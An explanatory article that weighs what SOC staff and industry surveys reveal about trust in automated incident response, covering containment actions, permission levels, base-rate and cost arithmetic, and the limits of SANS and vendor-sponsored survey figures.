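# Trust in automated incident response: what security operations staff and industry surveys say

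## How automated response works and why approval matters

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds to them. Software has done part of that work for decades, mostly by sifting logs and raising alarms. It can now also respond to an attack by disconnecting a computer, blocking traffic or disabling an account within seconds. Many SOCs that own such software still want a person to approve the action first. The usual explanation, which may well be right, is a lack of trust. What trusting the software means depends on what it does, to which machine, and how often it is wrong.

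### From alert to recovery

Suppose an office worker opens a file from an email. The file starts mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often abuse, which fetches more code from the attacker's server. The laptop's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each computer to detect attacks and can isolate the machine, raises an alert. The alert also goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the organization and raises alerts from them.

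An analyst then triages the alerts, which means deciding which are real and urgent and which to close. A false positive is an alert on harmless activity, and a false negative is a real attack that the tools miss or the analyst judges harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which tier 1 analysts triage the alerts and pass the ones they don't close to tier 2. A tier 2 analyst then investigates what the new code did, which other machines the laptop contacted, and whether the attacker has the user's password.

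*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides the response to a real attack into three jobs. Containment stops the attack from spreading. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as malware and hijacked accounts. Recovery returns the systems to normal, often from clean backups, and can take weeks or months.

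The argument over approval is mostly about containment, because containment has to happen early, before anyone knows exactly what happened. Attackers can be quick. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, an intruder found a badly configured database at 3:42 one morning in November 2021 and was downloading files onto the server at 3:44, according to the timeline reconstructed in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues.

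Software can go from alert to containment in about the same time. Microsoft published the timings of an mshta.exe attack on QNET, a direct-selling company that uses the Microsoft Defender security product. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation as the response at 09:25:02 and had isolated the computer by 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alert and with no analyst involved. Because this is a single success chosen by the seller, it is evidence of the software's speed but not of how often it isolates the wrong computer.

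Nelson and colleagues suggest only that organizations "consider" having their tools carry out some containment automatically. They make it a full recommendation that staff be able to choose containment actions by hand, either instead of the automatic ones or alongside them.

### Three things that go by the name of automation

A SOC manager who says the team has "automated" its response could mean any of at least three arrangements, which carry very different risks.

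The mildest form of automated response is evidence gathering. Software looks up who owns the affected laptop, whether the server it contacted has a bad reputation and what else happened on the account that day, then attaches the results to the alert. If the lookup is wrong, an analyst may lose time or draw a bad conclusion, but no computer goes offline.

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people write in advance. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) connects the security tools and runs the playbook. Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* documents a small one for isolating a computer. It takes a device ID, a host name, an IP address and a choice between full and selective isolation, with full as the default, and sends the isolation command. None of those inputs covers what the computer is for, so if the SOC wants to avoid isolating the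 payroll server, somebody has to build that check around the playbook. People still make the decision, but they make it beforehand and for a whole class of cases.

An AI SOC agent chooses its own steps when investigating alerts across several tools and, in some products, when responding to them. Gartner's *Sangfor A3 SecOps*, an October 2025 research note that carries the name of the vendor Sangfor, describes agents that tailor containment advice to the customer, and some that also carry it out. Gartner also warns that agents are prone to hallucinations and incorrect assumptions. *CAI Fluency* (2025) similarly distinguishes automation, which performs predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to changing circumstances.

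A team can read an entire playbook before switching it on. It can limit an agent's available actions and check the results, but it can't read the agent's decision in advance because the agent hasn't made it yet. The distinction is less clear in real products. Microsoft contrasts its automatic response with static playbooks, and its models did choose the action at QNET, but that action was a standard isolation playbook that an analyst could have run by hand.

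### Grades of permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme on the difference between what software can do and what its owner lets it do. Four grades of permission are enough for a SOC. Software that may only recommend suggests isolating a laptop, and the analyst does it. Software that may act after approval prepares the command and waits for the analyst to approve it. Software that may act and notify isolates the laptop at once and alerts the analyst, who can reverse it. Software that may act freely needs no one's agreement, and people hear about the action later or not at all. An autonomous SOC, in which machines handle everything from detection to response without people, would need that last grade at every stage.

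The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" recur in surveys. The first means that a person must approve an action before it happens, and the second means that a person watches and can stop or reverse it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets conditions for automated response both with and without human approval. Approval must be informed, which means the person must see the evidence and the uncertainty, and form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. This is hard for someone with a long queue, and an "approve" button alone is not enough. The system may act without approval only if the action is reversible and has limited consequences, a person can veto it in real time, and a person audits a sample of such actions afterwards.

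### What the actions do, and what they break

How reversible an action is turns out to depend a good deal on the machine.

Host isolation cuts a computer off from the network while the security tool keeps its own connection to it. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the manual for Defender, describes a "Release from isolation" button that reverses this, but the button needs that remaining connection. Computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover, and those behind a full VPN tunnel lose contact with Microsoft's service. If the button fails, an administrator must download a release script made for that one device, copy it to the computer and run it there, according to Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a guide for the security firm's customers. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V also blocks the traffic of every virtual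 machine on it.

Traffic blocking makes other equipment reject what a suspect machine or address sends. A router can drop everything from an outside address until someone removes the rule. Defender can also have every protected Windows computer refuse traffic to and from a suspect device, which is useful when that device does not run Defender. A block can cut off the wrong devices, because another device may be using the same IP address or the suspect may be a router that a whole office depends on. Microsoft displays a warning in both cases when a person starts the action, but the warning doesn't help if nobody is there to read it.

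Disabling an account locks out its owner as well as anyone who has stolen the password. Re-enabling it is quick, but many accounts belong to programs rather than people, and disabling one of these service accounts may stop whatever runs under it. Microsoft acknowledges that responders can't turn off service accounts, or the domain controllers that handle sign-ins on a Windows network, without risking business continuity. Defender has a milder option that leaves the account active but makes protected computers refuse certain connections from it. This block expires within five days. Lifting it sooner requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies, so the analyst on duty may not have it.

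An attacker might also trigger these actions on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, that under certain conditions an attacker could use automatic response to disable all of a company's user accounts.

### How many alerts are real

Human approval matters partly because most alerts are false. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an organization records 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. The detector then produces 9 true alerts (90% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about 8% of alerts are real. If each alert concerns a different computer, automatically isolating the computer behind every alert would cut off about 100 healthy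 machines a day.

Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise it only to 9%, whereas cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless events would raise it to 47%.

The underlying mistake is the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare attacks are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even if the detector missed nothing and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people stop trusting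 a device by the time half its alarms are false.

Measurements from a working SOC are rare. Yang and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts at the Illinois center from 2018 to 2022 and linked 0.01% of them to successful attacks. At least another 27% were failed attempts, and a further 49% were benign triggers, alarms that fire correctly on something with a legitimate explanation. Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also explained most "false positives" this way. The Illinois center is a single research site with an unusually open network, so the percentages may not apply to a bank, but the categories do, and they matter for response. A failed attempt is still a fair reason to block the address it came from, and the center has blocked some addresses automatically since 2020, but it doesn't justify isolating the computer that withstood the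 attempt.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and care caused by too many alerts, most of them false or trivial. Ndichu and colleagues give three measures of it: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the false positive rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Tired analysts suppress whole categories of alert or skim by severity score. Requiring approval doesn't solve the problem, because someone who gets 109 approval requests a day, 100 of them mistaken, is unlikely to study each one.

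Microsoft says its automatic containment acts at a confidence level of "99% or higher". The figure refers to precision, the share of the detector's verdicts that are right, and is a far stricter standard than a 1% false alarm rate. In the invented organization, a detector with 99% precision that correctly isolated 9 machines a day would also isolate a healthy one about once every eleven days. Microsoft measures the precision itself, partly by having its own experts classify incidents.

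### When acting without approval pays

Whether 8% or 99% is good enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, D the cost of a wrong action and L the loss avoided by not waiting for approval. Acting at once saves L with probability p and wastes D with probability 1 − p. It pays when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p > D / (L + D)

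This is ordinary decision theory for errors of unequal cost, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers in general form. In another invented example, L is $20,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, acting without approval is the better choice once the probability of attack exceeds about 2.4%. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $200,000 in lost sales, the threshold rises to about 91%.

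The hypothetical detector's 8% is well above the first threshold but far below the second. If all its alerts concerned laptops, automatic isolation would waste about $50,000 a day and save about $180,000. Even so, few organizations would accept it. The rule counts each mistake as a separate $500 cost, but cutting off a hundred employees in one day would probably overwhelm the help desk.

L also depends on how quickly an analyst can respond, because it covers only the damage done while the software waits for approval. If quick approval during office hours reduces L to $1,000, the laptop's threshold rises to 33%, and the software should then get approval before acting on the same detector's alerts.

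*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies a threshold of this kind to figures from the casino company MGM Resorts. Containment costs $15 million, the expected loss is about $92.6 million and the probability of exploitation is 0.739. The threshold is $15 million divided by 73.9% of the loss, or 0.219. This formula differs slightly from the one above because it seems to include the cost of containment whether or not the attack is real. In the model, the estimated probability of attack crosses the threshold after 58 seconds. With a better detector, it would cross sooner, but the threshold would stay the same because it depends on the cost of containment, the expected loss and the probability of exploitation.

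Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* without using monetary values. They score the autonomy a task should get as A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analyst's trust, all between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. With trust and both weights held at 0.5, a task that scores 0.1 for both complexity and risk gets an autonomy of 0.95, in the highest of their five levels, while one that scores 0.9 for both gets 0.55, in the middle level.

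The answer to "Do you trust automation?" therefore depends on the asset and the action. A SOC manager can let software isolate laptops overnight but require approval before it acts on the payment server, without changing their opinion of the software. If a survey offers only yes and no, that manager could truthfully choose either.

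## What the SANS surveys found

The SANS Institute (2026) calls itself by far the largest provider of cybersecurity training and certification, and it surveys security staff every year. Three of its survey series touch on automated response: one on AI, one on SOCs, and one on detection and response. Their questions are much broader than the decision a SOC manager faces. They don't distinguish a laptop from a payment server, and they rarely distinguish isolating a machine from looking up its owner.

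### Who answers and who pays

SANS surveys volunteers rather than a random sample. It advertised its 2021 survey for five or six weeks through newsletters, social media and weekly opt-in emails, according to its brochure for sponsors, *SANS 2021 SOC Survey*. SANS puts its audience at more than 500,000 security professionals, and each of the surveys below drew between about 300 and 536 respondents. People who follow a training company and volunteer for a survey on AI are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, but nobody knows by how much. Any margin of error given here covers only the chance variation in a random sample of the same size, so the real uncertainty is larger.

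Security vendors pay for the reports. In a brochure for the 2026 AI Survey, the SANS Institute (2026) named 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Swimlane, which sells security automation. In another brochure, *2024 Detection & Response Survey*, SANS offered sponsors a branded copy of the report, the right to reuse its content and a guaranteed 500 "leads", meaning potential customers who agree to hear from the sponsor. SANS instructors write the reports, and SANS calls the detection and response series "independent, vendor-neutral". Nothing suggests that a sponsor changed a figure, but the arrangement gives the results to marketing departments, and some of them have exaggerated them.

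### Confidence in AI, task by task

The closest SANS comes to asking about trust is one question in its 2026 AI Survey, which Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*. SANS asked, "How confident are you in AI-generated security decisions without human interaction", followed by a list of areas. The survey had 536 respondents, all at organizations that use AI or plan to. Only 10% of them, about 54 people, were SOC analysts.

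| Area | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Spotting unusual behavior | 29% |
| None applicable | 7% |

The question begins "How confident", but it asked respondents to select all that apply, so they couldn't give a degree of confidence. A tick presumably means "confident enough", but an empty box could mean distrust, no experience of AI in that area, or haste. The survey therefore doesn't show that the 63% who left the incident response box empty distrust AI there. It also doesn't show that 93% trust AI to work alone somewhere, even though only 7% chose "none applicable".

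More respondents selected incident response than confirming a real threat, so at least 7% of the sample were confident in AI's ability to respond to incidents but not in its ability to confirm that they were real. Hardly anyone would answer that way if they were picturing an AI that decides by itself to isolate computers. Those respondents may have had in mind an AI that takes over once an analyst has confirmed the attack, or one that only writes up the case. Bromiley considers the 30% for confirming threats the figure to watch because every later step of a response depends on that confirmation, which seems right whatever kind of AI respondents had in mind.

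The finding that 39% use AI for "automated incident response" has a similar problem. Bromiley doesn't define the phrase, which could cover anything from gathering evidence to disabling an account. SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (2025) found that 26% used AI to respond to incidents a year earlier. The 13-point difference may be a real increase, or the two questionnaires may have described the activity differently.

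Another 7% of respondents already using AI for security, or about 5% of the whole sample, call their deployment "fully autonomous", which the questionnaire explained as operating with very little oversight. Respondents chose one label for everything their organization does with AI, and the alternatives included "mission-critical" and "mature production". The 7% might therefore overcount or undercount the SOCs that let AI contain attacks by itself, since a company whose AI sorts logs unsupervised could have chosen "fully autonomous", and one that lets AI isolate laptops could have chosen "mission-critical".

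Bromiley writes that the argument over whether AI belongs in security work is settled. The sample included no organizations without an interest in AI, so respondents were likely to agree. Bromiley also works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI SOC agent. The report discloses this in its biographical note, and a different SANS instructor, Foster Nethercott, designed the survey. The figures show no obvious slant, since many of them are unflattering to AI, but the claim that the argument is settled suits Bromiley's employer.

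### How often AI misleads its users

SANS also asked how many times in the past 12 months guidance from an AI security tool had led the team in the wrong direction. Thirty-two percent said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, 13% said eleven to twenty, and 9% said more than twenty. The rest didn't know or didn't use AI.

About two-thirds of teams had found a mistake in their AI's output, and roughly one in five had done so more than ten times. These figures don't show how often the teams had used the AI. Twenty bad answers in 10,000 alerts would be an error rate of 0.2%, which most SOCs would welcome, while five in ten would be a reason to switch the tool off. The question also captures only the errors that somebody noticed. Teams that check everything will report more of them than teams that don't check, and some of the remaining 32% may have checked nothing.

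In SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 AI Survey* (2024), 39% of organizations using AI reported significant shortcomings in how it detected or responded to threats. That share rose to 45% in 2025 and 63% in 2026, according to Bromiley, who lists false positives, unfamiliar attacks and hallucinations as the main failures. Bromiley prefers the simpler explanation that teams run into more of AI's faults as they use it more, though AI could also have become less reliable. The share using AI for security rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. According to an infographic for the *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (2025), the 2025 figure covers only organizations that already used AI for something. The 2026 sample also includes some that were still planning to use it, so the increase might be even larger on a like-for-like basis.

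In *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, written for Swimlane, Robbins (2026) wrote that only 37% of respondents "actually trust" AI, a figure reached by subtracting the 63% who reported a shortcoming from 100%. But people can still trust a tool after reporting a shortcoming. An analyst may know that it misses new kinds of attack and still let it isolate laptops. The absence of a complaint doesn't necessarily show trust either, since a team that has barely tried its AI would have little to complain about. The mistake is easy to miss because 37% is also, by coincidence, the share who selected incident response in the confidence question.

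Few teams collect the data they need to judge how much to trust their AI. Only 25% track recall, the share of real attacks that the AI catches, and 17% track its false-positive rate. 37% track precision, which a SOC needs to know before it lets an AI act without approval. The most common measures are time and money saved (45%) and the reduction in false-positive alerts (41%). An AI can score well on both by closing alerts that it should have escalated. Some 41% of teams run the AI alongside their older systems and compare the results, which would expose at least some of those misses.

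### Leaders and practitioners

A separate group of 57 senior security leaders answered some of the same questions, and 50% of them said their organization has a formal AI risk management program, compared with 36% of the practitioners. The difference matters for automated response because such a program would normally define what an AI may do and who has to approve it. Bromiley considers the gap a real difference in perception because the wording was identical, and argues that a program does little governing if staff can't see it.

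That may be so, but the leaders and practitioners weren't paired by employer, so the leaders may work at organizations with more formal programs. Fifty-seven is also a small sample, and in random samples of these sizes, a 14-point gap would be compatible with a true difference of anything from almost nothing to about 28 points. Bromiley adds that some leaders claim a formal program while also describing their policies as early-stage, but 50% gave the first answer and 44% the second, so the two groups may not overlap at all.

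Leaders and practitioners worry about somewhat different things. Leaders most often named the effectiveness of vendors' products and the vendors' handling of data, both at 42%. Practitioners most often named the transparency of AI decisions, at 40%, compared with 33% of leaders. An analyst who can't see why the AI reached a verdict has to accept it blindly or redo the work, and redoing it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. One respondent described treating the AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks. In 2025 the main difficulty had been connecting AI to existing systems.

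### AI without a procedure

The SOC Survey is the oldest of the three series, and its respondents are more directly involved in the work. Crowley (2026), *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, covers 444 practitioners, of whom 86 were SOC analysts, the largest group. About 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning in the SOC, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow, while the other 43% use it without one.

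Crowley presents this as adoption running ahead of integration. The comparison with the previous year is slightly more favorable. In Crowley (2025), *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, 40% used AI outside any defined workflow. No other answer drew more than 30%, so at most 30% used it within one. Informal use therefore grew by about three points in a year, and formal use by at least six.

Neither figure is strong evidence about automated response. A defined workflow may require approval at every step, and use outside a workflow often means an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot, which takes no computer offline. If anything, the 43% suggests that many analysts trust AI enough to use it without being told to. Crowley's worry in 2026 is too much trust, where an analyst accepts confident, well-formatted output without the skill to challenge it.

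In the 2025 survey, SOC staff rated their satisfaction with their tools out of 4. Only EDR scored above 3. Two of the three AI technologies came last, and generative language tools scored 2. Crowley blamed the way organizations introduce these tools, often with no clear owner, budget or plan, and noted that asset discovery tools ranked last in 2017 but later rose to the middle. EDR ranked first again in the 2026 report, which gives no score for AI, and only about 150 people answered the satisfaction questions that year.

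In the 2025 ratings, respondents gave AI low marks, but among the capabilities used in incident response, they were most satisfied with EDR and with containing the adversary. This is evidence against a general distrust of automatic action. Satisfaction with EDR doesn't prove that anyone lets it isolate computers by itself, but SOC staff evidently don't object to containment tools.

In *2025 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Swimlane argued that data from the same survey "underscores the need for AI automation solutions", even though AI tools came last in it. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper on SANS's college website, says the survey found that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts, but Crowley's published report doesn't contain that figure.

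### Whether fully automated response declined

The Detection and Response Survey has the most direct figures on automated response, and they appear to show a retreat from full automation. The share of respondents who had fully automated their response fell from 16% in the *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024) to 13% in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025). Lemon suggests that the drop reflects caution about false positives and disruption to the business.

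The change between the 2024 and 2025 surveys is too small to call a decline in automated response. The question seems to be the same in both years. In 2025 it was "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?", with a choice of fully, partially, not at all or unsure, and the 2024 results follow the same pattern. The respondents differed, however. There were almost 400 in 2024. In 2025 there were about 300, judging by the 51 who worked in banking and finance and made up 17% of the total. Education was one of the four largest industries in 2024, but technology replaced it in 2025. Even with random samples, a three-point drop in full automation between groups this small would be compatible with a true change anywhere from an eight-point fall to a two-point rise. The share with partial automation rose from 64% to 66%, so the share with at least some automated response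 hardly moved, from 80% to 79%.

It isn't clear what "fully" means either. A SOC could have fully integrated automated response, with every tool connected to a set of playbooks, and still require a person to trigger them. The wording mattered in the 2024 survey. When a second question asked how they respond to threats, only 8% of respondents chose "fully automated response systems", half the share who had said "fully" to the other question. Another 68% called their response semi-automated and 23% called it manual.

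OPSWAT's *SANS Detection & Response Survey*, a vendor's page promoting the 2025 results, reports the 13% as "only a fraction trust fully automated response". But SANS had asked what respondents had installed, so on this reading a small company that couldn't afford a SOAR platform would count as distrustful.

Lemon's explanation might still be right, although the survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons. False positives were the most common difficulty in detecting threats in both years, named by 64% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The share who encounter them "very frequently", which the questionnaire defined as more than 80%, rose from 13% to 20%. An analyst who spends the day closing false alarms has good reason not to let the same alarms disconnect computers. But many respondents seem to want more automation than they have. In 2025, 52% listed a lack of automation among their difficulties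 in responding to threats, and 47% expected its role to increase significantly over the next few years, up from 36%.

The share who said they respond to confirmed threats "within seconds" fell from 8% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, a bigger drop than chance would easily produce in random samples. But SANS also changed the explanation in the question. In 2024 it asked how soon organizations "start scoping and containment", and in 2025 it asked for the time between detection and "scoping/containment", which some people may have taken to mean the time to finish both. Lemon attributes the slowdown to more complex incidents, but the new wording would explain it about as well.

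Opinion of AI threat detection barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although the share of respondents who find AI tools "extremely effective" at it appears to have fallen from 22% to 16%. The 2024 percentages leave out people who don't use such tools. The 2025 percentages add up to only 65%, presumably because non-users are still in the total. Among those who gave a rating in 2025, 25% chose "extremely effective", 55% "effective" and 20% "not effective", compared with 22%, 57% and 21% in 2024.

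*SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (2026) announces that the SANS Institute will present the results of the survey's third edition on December 9, 2026. If the new figure is about 13%, the small drop in 2025 would look like random variation around a stable level.

### Cost and engineering effort

SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations*, a separate survey from June 2024, also directly covers why organizations don't automate. Among the reasons, 42% cited lack of budget, 41% lack of technical skills and 29% lack of management support. About 68% said the hardest thing about SOAR was the engineering effort of deploying and maintaining the automation, and 48% named the cost of the software. SANS's published summary gives no figure for distrust or fear of breaking something. That could mean few people chose those reasons, or that the questionnaire didn't offer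 them.

These answers make low automation weaker evidence of low trust. Someone has to write each playbook, test it and update it whenever the network changes, and a SOC without that person will keep isolating laptops by hand, however much it trusts the software. Respondents had most often automated phishing response (52%), vulnerability management (43%) and adding background information to alerts (42%), and SANS describes the successes as mature, well-understood processes. Such work is both easier to automate and less frightening to hand over, so the list is equally consistent with engineering effort or fear being the obstacle.

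Respondents wanted to automate much more than phishing response. About 45% aimed to automate at least half of their incident response, and another 35% at least three-quarters of it. SANS didn't specify in its summary how much of that would be containment, or how much would still need a person's approval.

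## Vendor-sponsored surveys and the forecasts of analyst firms

SANS sells sponsorship of each survey to many vendors, but most other figures on trust in automated response come from surveys that a single vendor paid for. Some of these include questions that address approval more directly than any SANS question. But the share of respondents who seem happy to leave a job to AI ranges from about a tenth to nearly all, depending on the question and who answered it.

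### How a sponsored survey is made

A vendor typically hires a research firm, which sends a questionnaire to people in the industry, discards unusable replies and writes a report. The vendor then picks a few figures for a press release, and trade journalists repeat them.

The Ponemon Institute has run surveys for security vendors for more than a decade, and it sometimes publishes the whole questionnaire. Its *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), sponsored by the software company OpenText, is based on 1,878 usable replies from the 56,779 IT and IT security practitioners it approached, a response rate of 3.3%. Ponemon excluded people whose organizations had no plans to adopt AI, and only 20% of those who remained worked in IT security. It warns that the people who didn't reply may think quite differently.

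Forty-seven percent of respondents agreed that "Our AI models can learn robust norms and make safe decisions autonomously," while 41% disagreed and 12% were unsure. Ponemon calls organizations "skeptical" in its heading for this result, although more respondents agreed than disagreed. Separately, 51% agreed that AI governance needs human oversight "because of the speed in which attackers can adapt". Speed is the usual argument for leaving people out, so it is a strange reason for oversight, and someone who wants oversight because AI makes mistakes could reasonably have disagreed with the statement.

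Ponemon also compares the "C-suite" with "those in the trenches". Its C-suite consists of everyone from supervisor upwards, which is 56% of the sample. Only about one in nine of this group is an executive or vice president. Half of the people in the trenches are administrators, consultants and others rather than technical staff.

### Alarm and reassurance

A vendor selling AI benefits from alarming figures about alerts, because they describe a problem that hiring won't solve. It also benefits from figures showing growing trust, because buyers feel safer doing what their peers do. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports both kinds of figure from one survey by Dropzone AI, which sells an AI SOC agent. According to the survey, 55% of alerts are never investigated, and 39% of respondents already use AI for autonomous investigations. Even distrust can help sales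 if the vendor presents its own product as the trustworthy one. The sample and wording of a survey are therefore better guides to whether the sponsor influenced it than the direction of its results.

Alert counts deserve particular suspicion. Ponemon's 2026 study of SOCs, which the AI vendor Crogl commissioned, surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America. According to Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), the average organization receives 4,330 alerts a day and investigates 37% of them. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) adds that seven people handle the alerts. These figures imply about 229 investigations per person per day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. But Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by another vendor, reports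 that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. Either Ponemon's respondents count very brief checks as investigations, or the averages don't describe any real team.

The second explanation is quite likely. Prophet's median organization gets about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones pull the mean up to nearly 1,000. A vendor that quotes the mean makes the typical SOC look about ten times busier than it is. In the OpenText study, Ponemon also calculates averages from answer ranges such as "More than 50 percent". If it did the same with alerts, the result would depend partly on the number it chose for the open-ended top range.

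In 2015, Ponemon surveyed 630 US practitioners for the security vendor Damballa, according to CRN's *Rising Tide Of Malware Alerts Proving Costly, Study Finds*. Organizations received about 17,000 malware alerts a week, considered 19% of them reliable and investigated 4%, according to SC Media's *False malware alerts cost organizations $1.27M annually, report says*. The increase from 4% to 37% doesn't show progress, because the 2015 survey covered only malware alerts.

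### Two Ponemon studies with opposite results

Ponemon asked respondents nearly the same two questions in 2025 and 2026, for different sponsors: how effective AI in the SOC is at reducing threats, and how effective human analysts are as the final line of defense.

In *The 2025 Study on the State of AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), which the Ponemon Institute conducted for the vendor MixMode, 57% of respondents rated AI highly and 50% rated analysts highly. In the Crogl study, 44% rated AI highly and 52% rated analysts highly. Each result suits its sponsor, since MixMode's chief executive describes an AI built to automate the work of SOC teams (quoted in Wiens, 2025, *MixMode Releases 2025 State of AI in Cybersecurity Report*), while Crogl says its product augments analysts rather than replacing them.

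Differences between the samples could explain the reversal, even if neither sponsor slanted its survey. All 685 of MixMode's respondents worked at organizations that had adopted AI, whereas only 62% of organizations in the Crogl study had done so. MixMode's respondents were also responsible for evaluating or selecting AI security tools, and people who chose a tool have some reason to rate it well.

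Journalists then changed the meaning of the 44%. CIO Dive reported it as the share who consider AI "on its own" an effective last line of defense, and TechSpective also wrote of "AI alone". Crogl's release refers only to "AI in the SOC", which normally means AI working alongside analysts, and the figure there is about reducing threats rather than serving as the last line of defense. The study therefore didn't compare people with machines at the same job, and it can't show whether respondents would let AI act without approval.

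### What the wording does to the answer

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace, whose AI can stop attacks by itself, asked respondents how much autonomy AI has in their SOC today. Fourteen percent said AI can act independently, "including taking some remediation actions"; 70% said it can act with human approval; and 13% said it only recommends.

This is the most useful question in any of the vendor surveys because its options resemble the levels of permission that SOCs actually grant. A SOC that lets AI isolate laptops but not servers belongs in the 14%, because the top option requires only "some" actions. But the question asks only about AI, so a SOC with an ordinary playbook that isolates laptops automatically could truthfully choose a lower level. The 14% therefore probably understates how many SOCs allow some containment without approval.

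Darktrace also reports that 89% have good visibility into their AI's reasoning, while 74% are limiting its autonomy until explainability improves. At least 63% must have said both. They may be able to read the AI's explanation without being sure that it is complete, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded responsible. Darktrace's blog post *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) subtracts the 14% from 100% and says that 86% don't allow AI "even small remediation actions without human oversight". The questionnaire's options didn't mention small actions, and the 86% includes people who weren't sure. The post then argues that removing the human from the loop saves valuable time.

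Other vendors asked about trust, readiness or the future. *State of Security 2025* (2025), from the SIEM vendor Splunk, draws on a survey of more than 2,000 security professionals, and BetaNews' *AI-powered threats highlight the need for a unified approach to SOCs* reports the survey's result on trust. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) covers 100 security leaders. Torq, another seller of AI SOC agents, asked about triage, and Abnormal AI's *Human-Centered AI* reports expectations for the autonomous SOC. The table compares the wordings given in these vendors' published results with those of Darktrace, Dropzone and Ponemon.

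| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk | They trust AI "completely" for mission-critical tasks | 11% |
| Darktrace | AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |
| Strike48 | They are ready to automate first-level SOC work fully | 22% |
| Torq | They use AI for triage | 35% |
| Dropzone, in Kelly | They use AI for autonomous investigations | 39% |
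| Ponemon Institute for OpenText | Their AI models can make safe decisions autonomously | 47% |
| Abnormal AI | Autonomous SOCs will soon become the norm | 75% of leaders, 80% of analysts |
| Strike48 | AI agents should do first-level SOC work | 84% |
| Torq | They are confident AI can handle triage | 97% |

Splunk's 11% is low largely because of the word "completely", which rules out anyone who would make an exception even for the payment server.

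In Strike48's survey, agreement among the same 100 leaders fell from 84% to 22% when the wording changed from "should be doing" to "ready to fully automate". Strike48 presents the difference as a gap between belief and deployment. But a leader who wants agents to do first-level work while an analyst watches would agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, even if their deployment already matched their beliefs.

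Apart from Darktrace's, none of these questions clearly involves an action that could take a computer offline. Investigation and triage produce only a verdict.

A Swimlane survey from August and September 2026 comes closest to addressing whether it matters which computer is at stake. It covered 500 security workers in the US and the UK (Kitson, 2026, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*), all at organizations already using AI (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). They most often preferred their own judgment when the evidence contradicted the AI, or when following its advice could disrupt business operations or critical systems. This looks more like weighing the harm a wrong action could do than a general distrust of AI. Their greatest worry about using more AI was that analysts would rely on it too much.

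Respondents do cite distrust when a survey offers it as an obstacle. Opinion Matters surveyed 750 senior security professionals for the vendor ThreatQuotient, and BetaNews' *Security teams want automation but 96 percent face problems implementing it* lists lack of trust in the outcomes among the main problems, along with the limits of the technology and a shortage of time. But the 96% includes everyone who reported any problem, and BetaNews doesn't say how many named trust.

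### Managers and analysts

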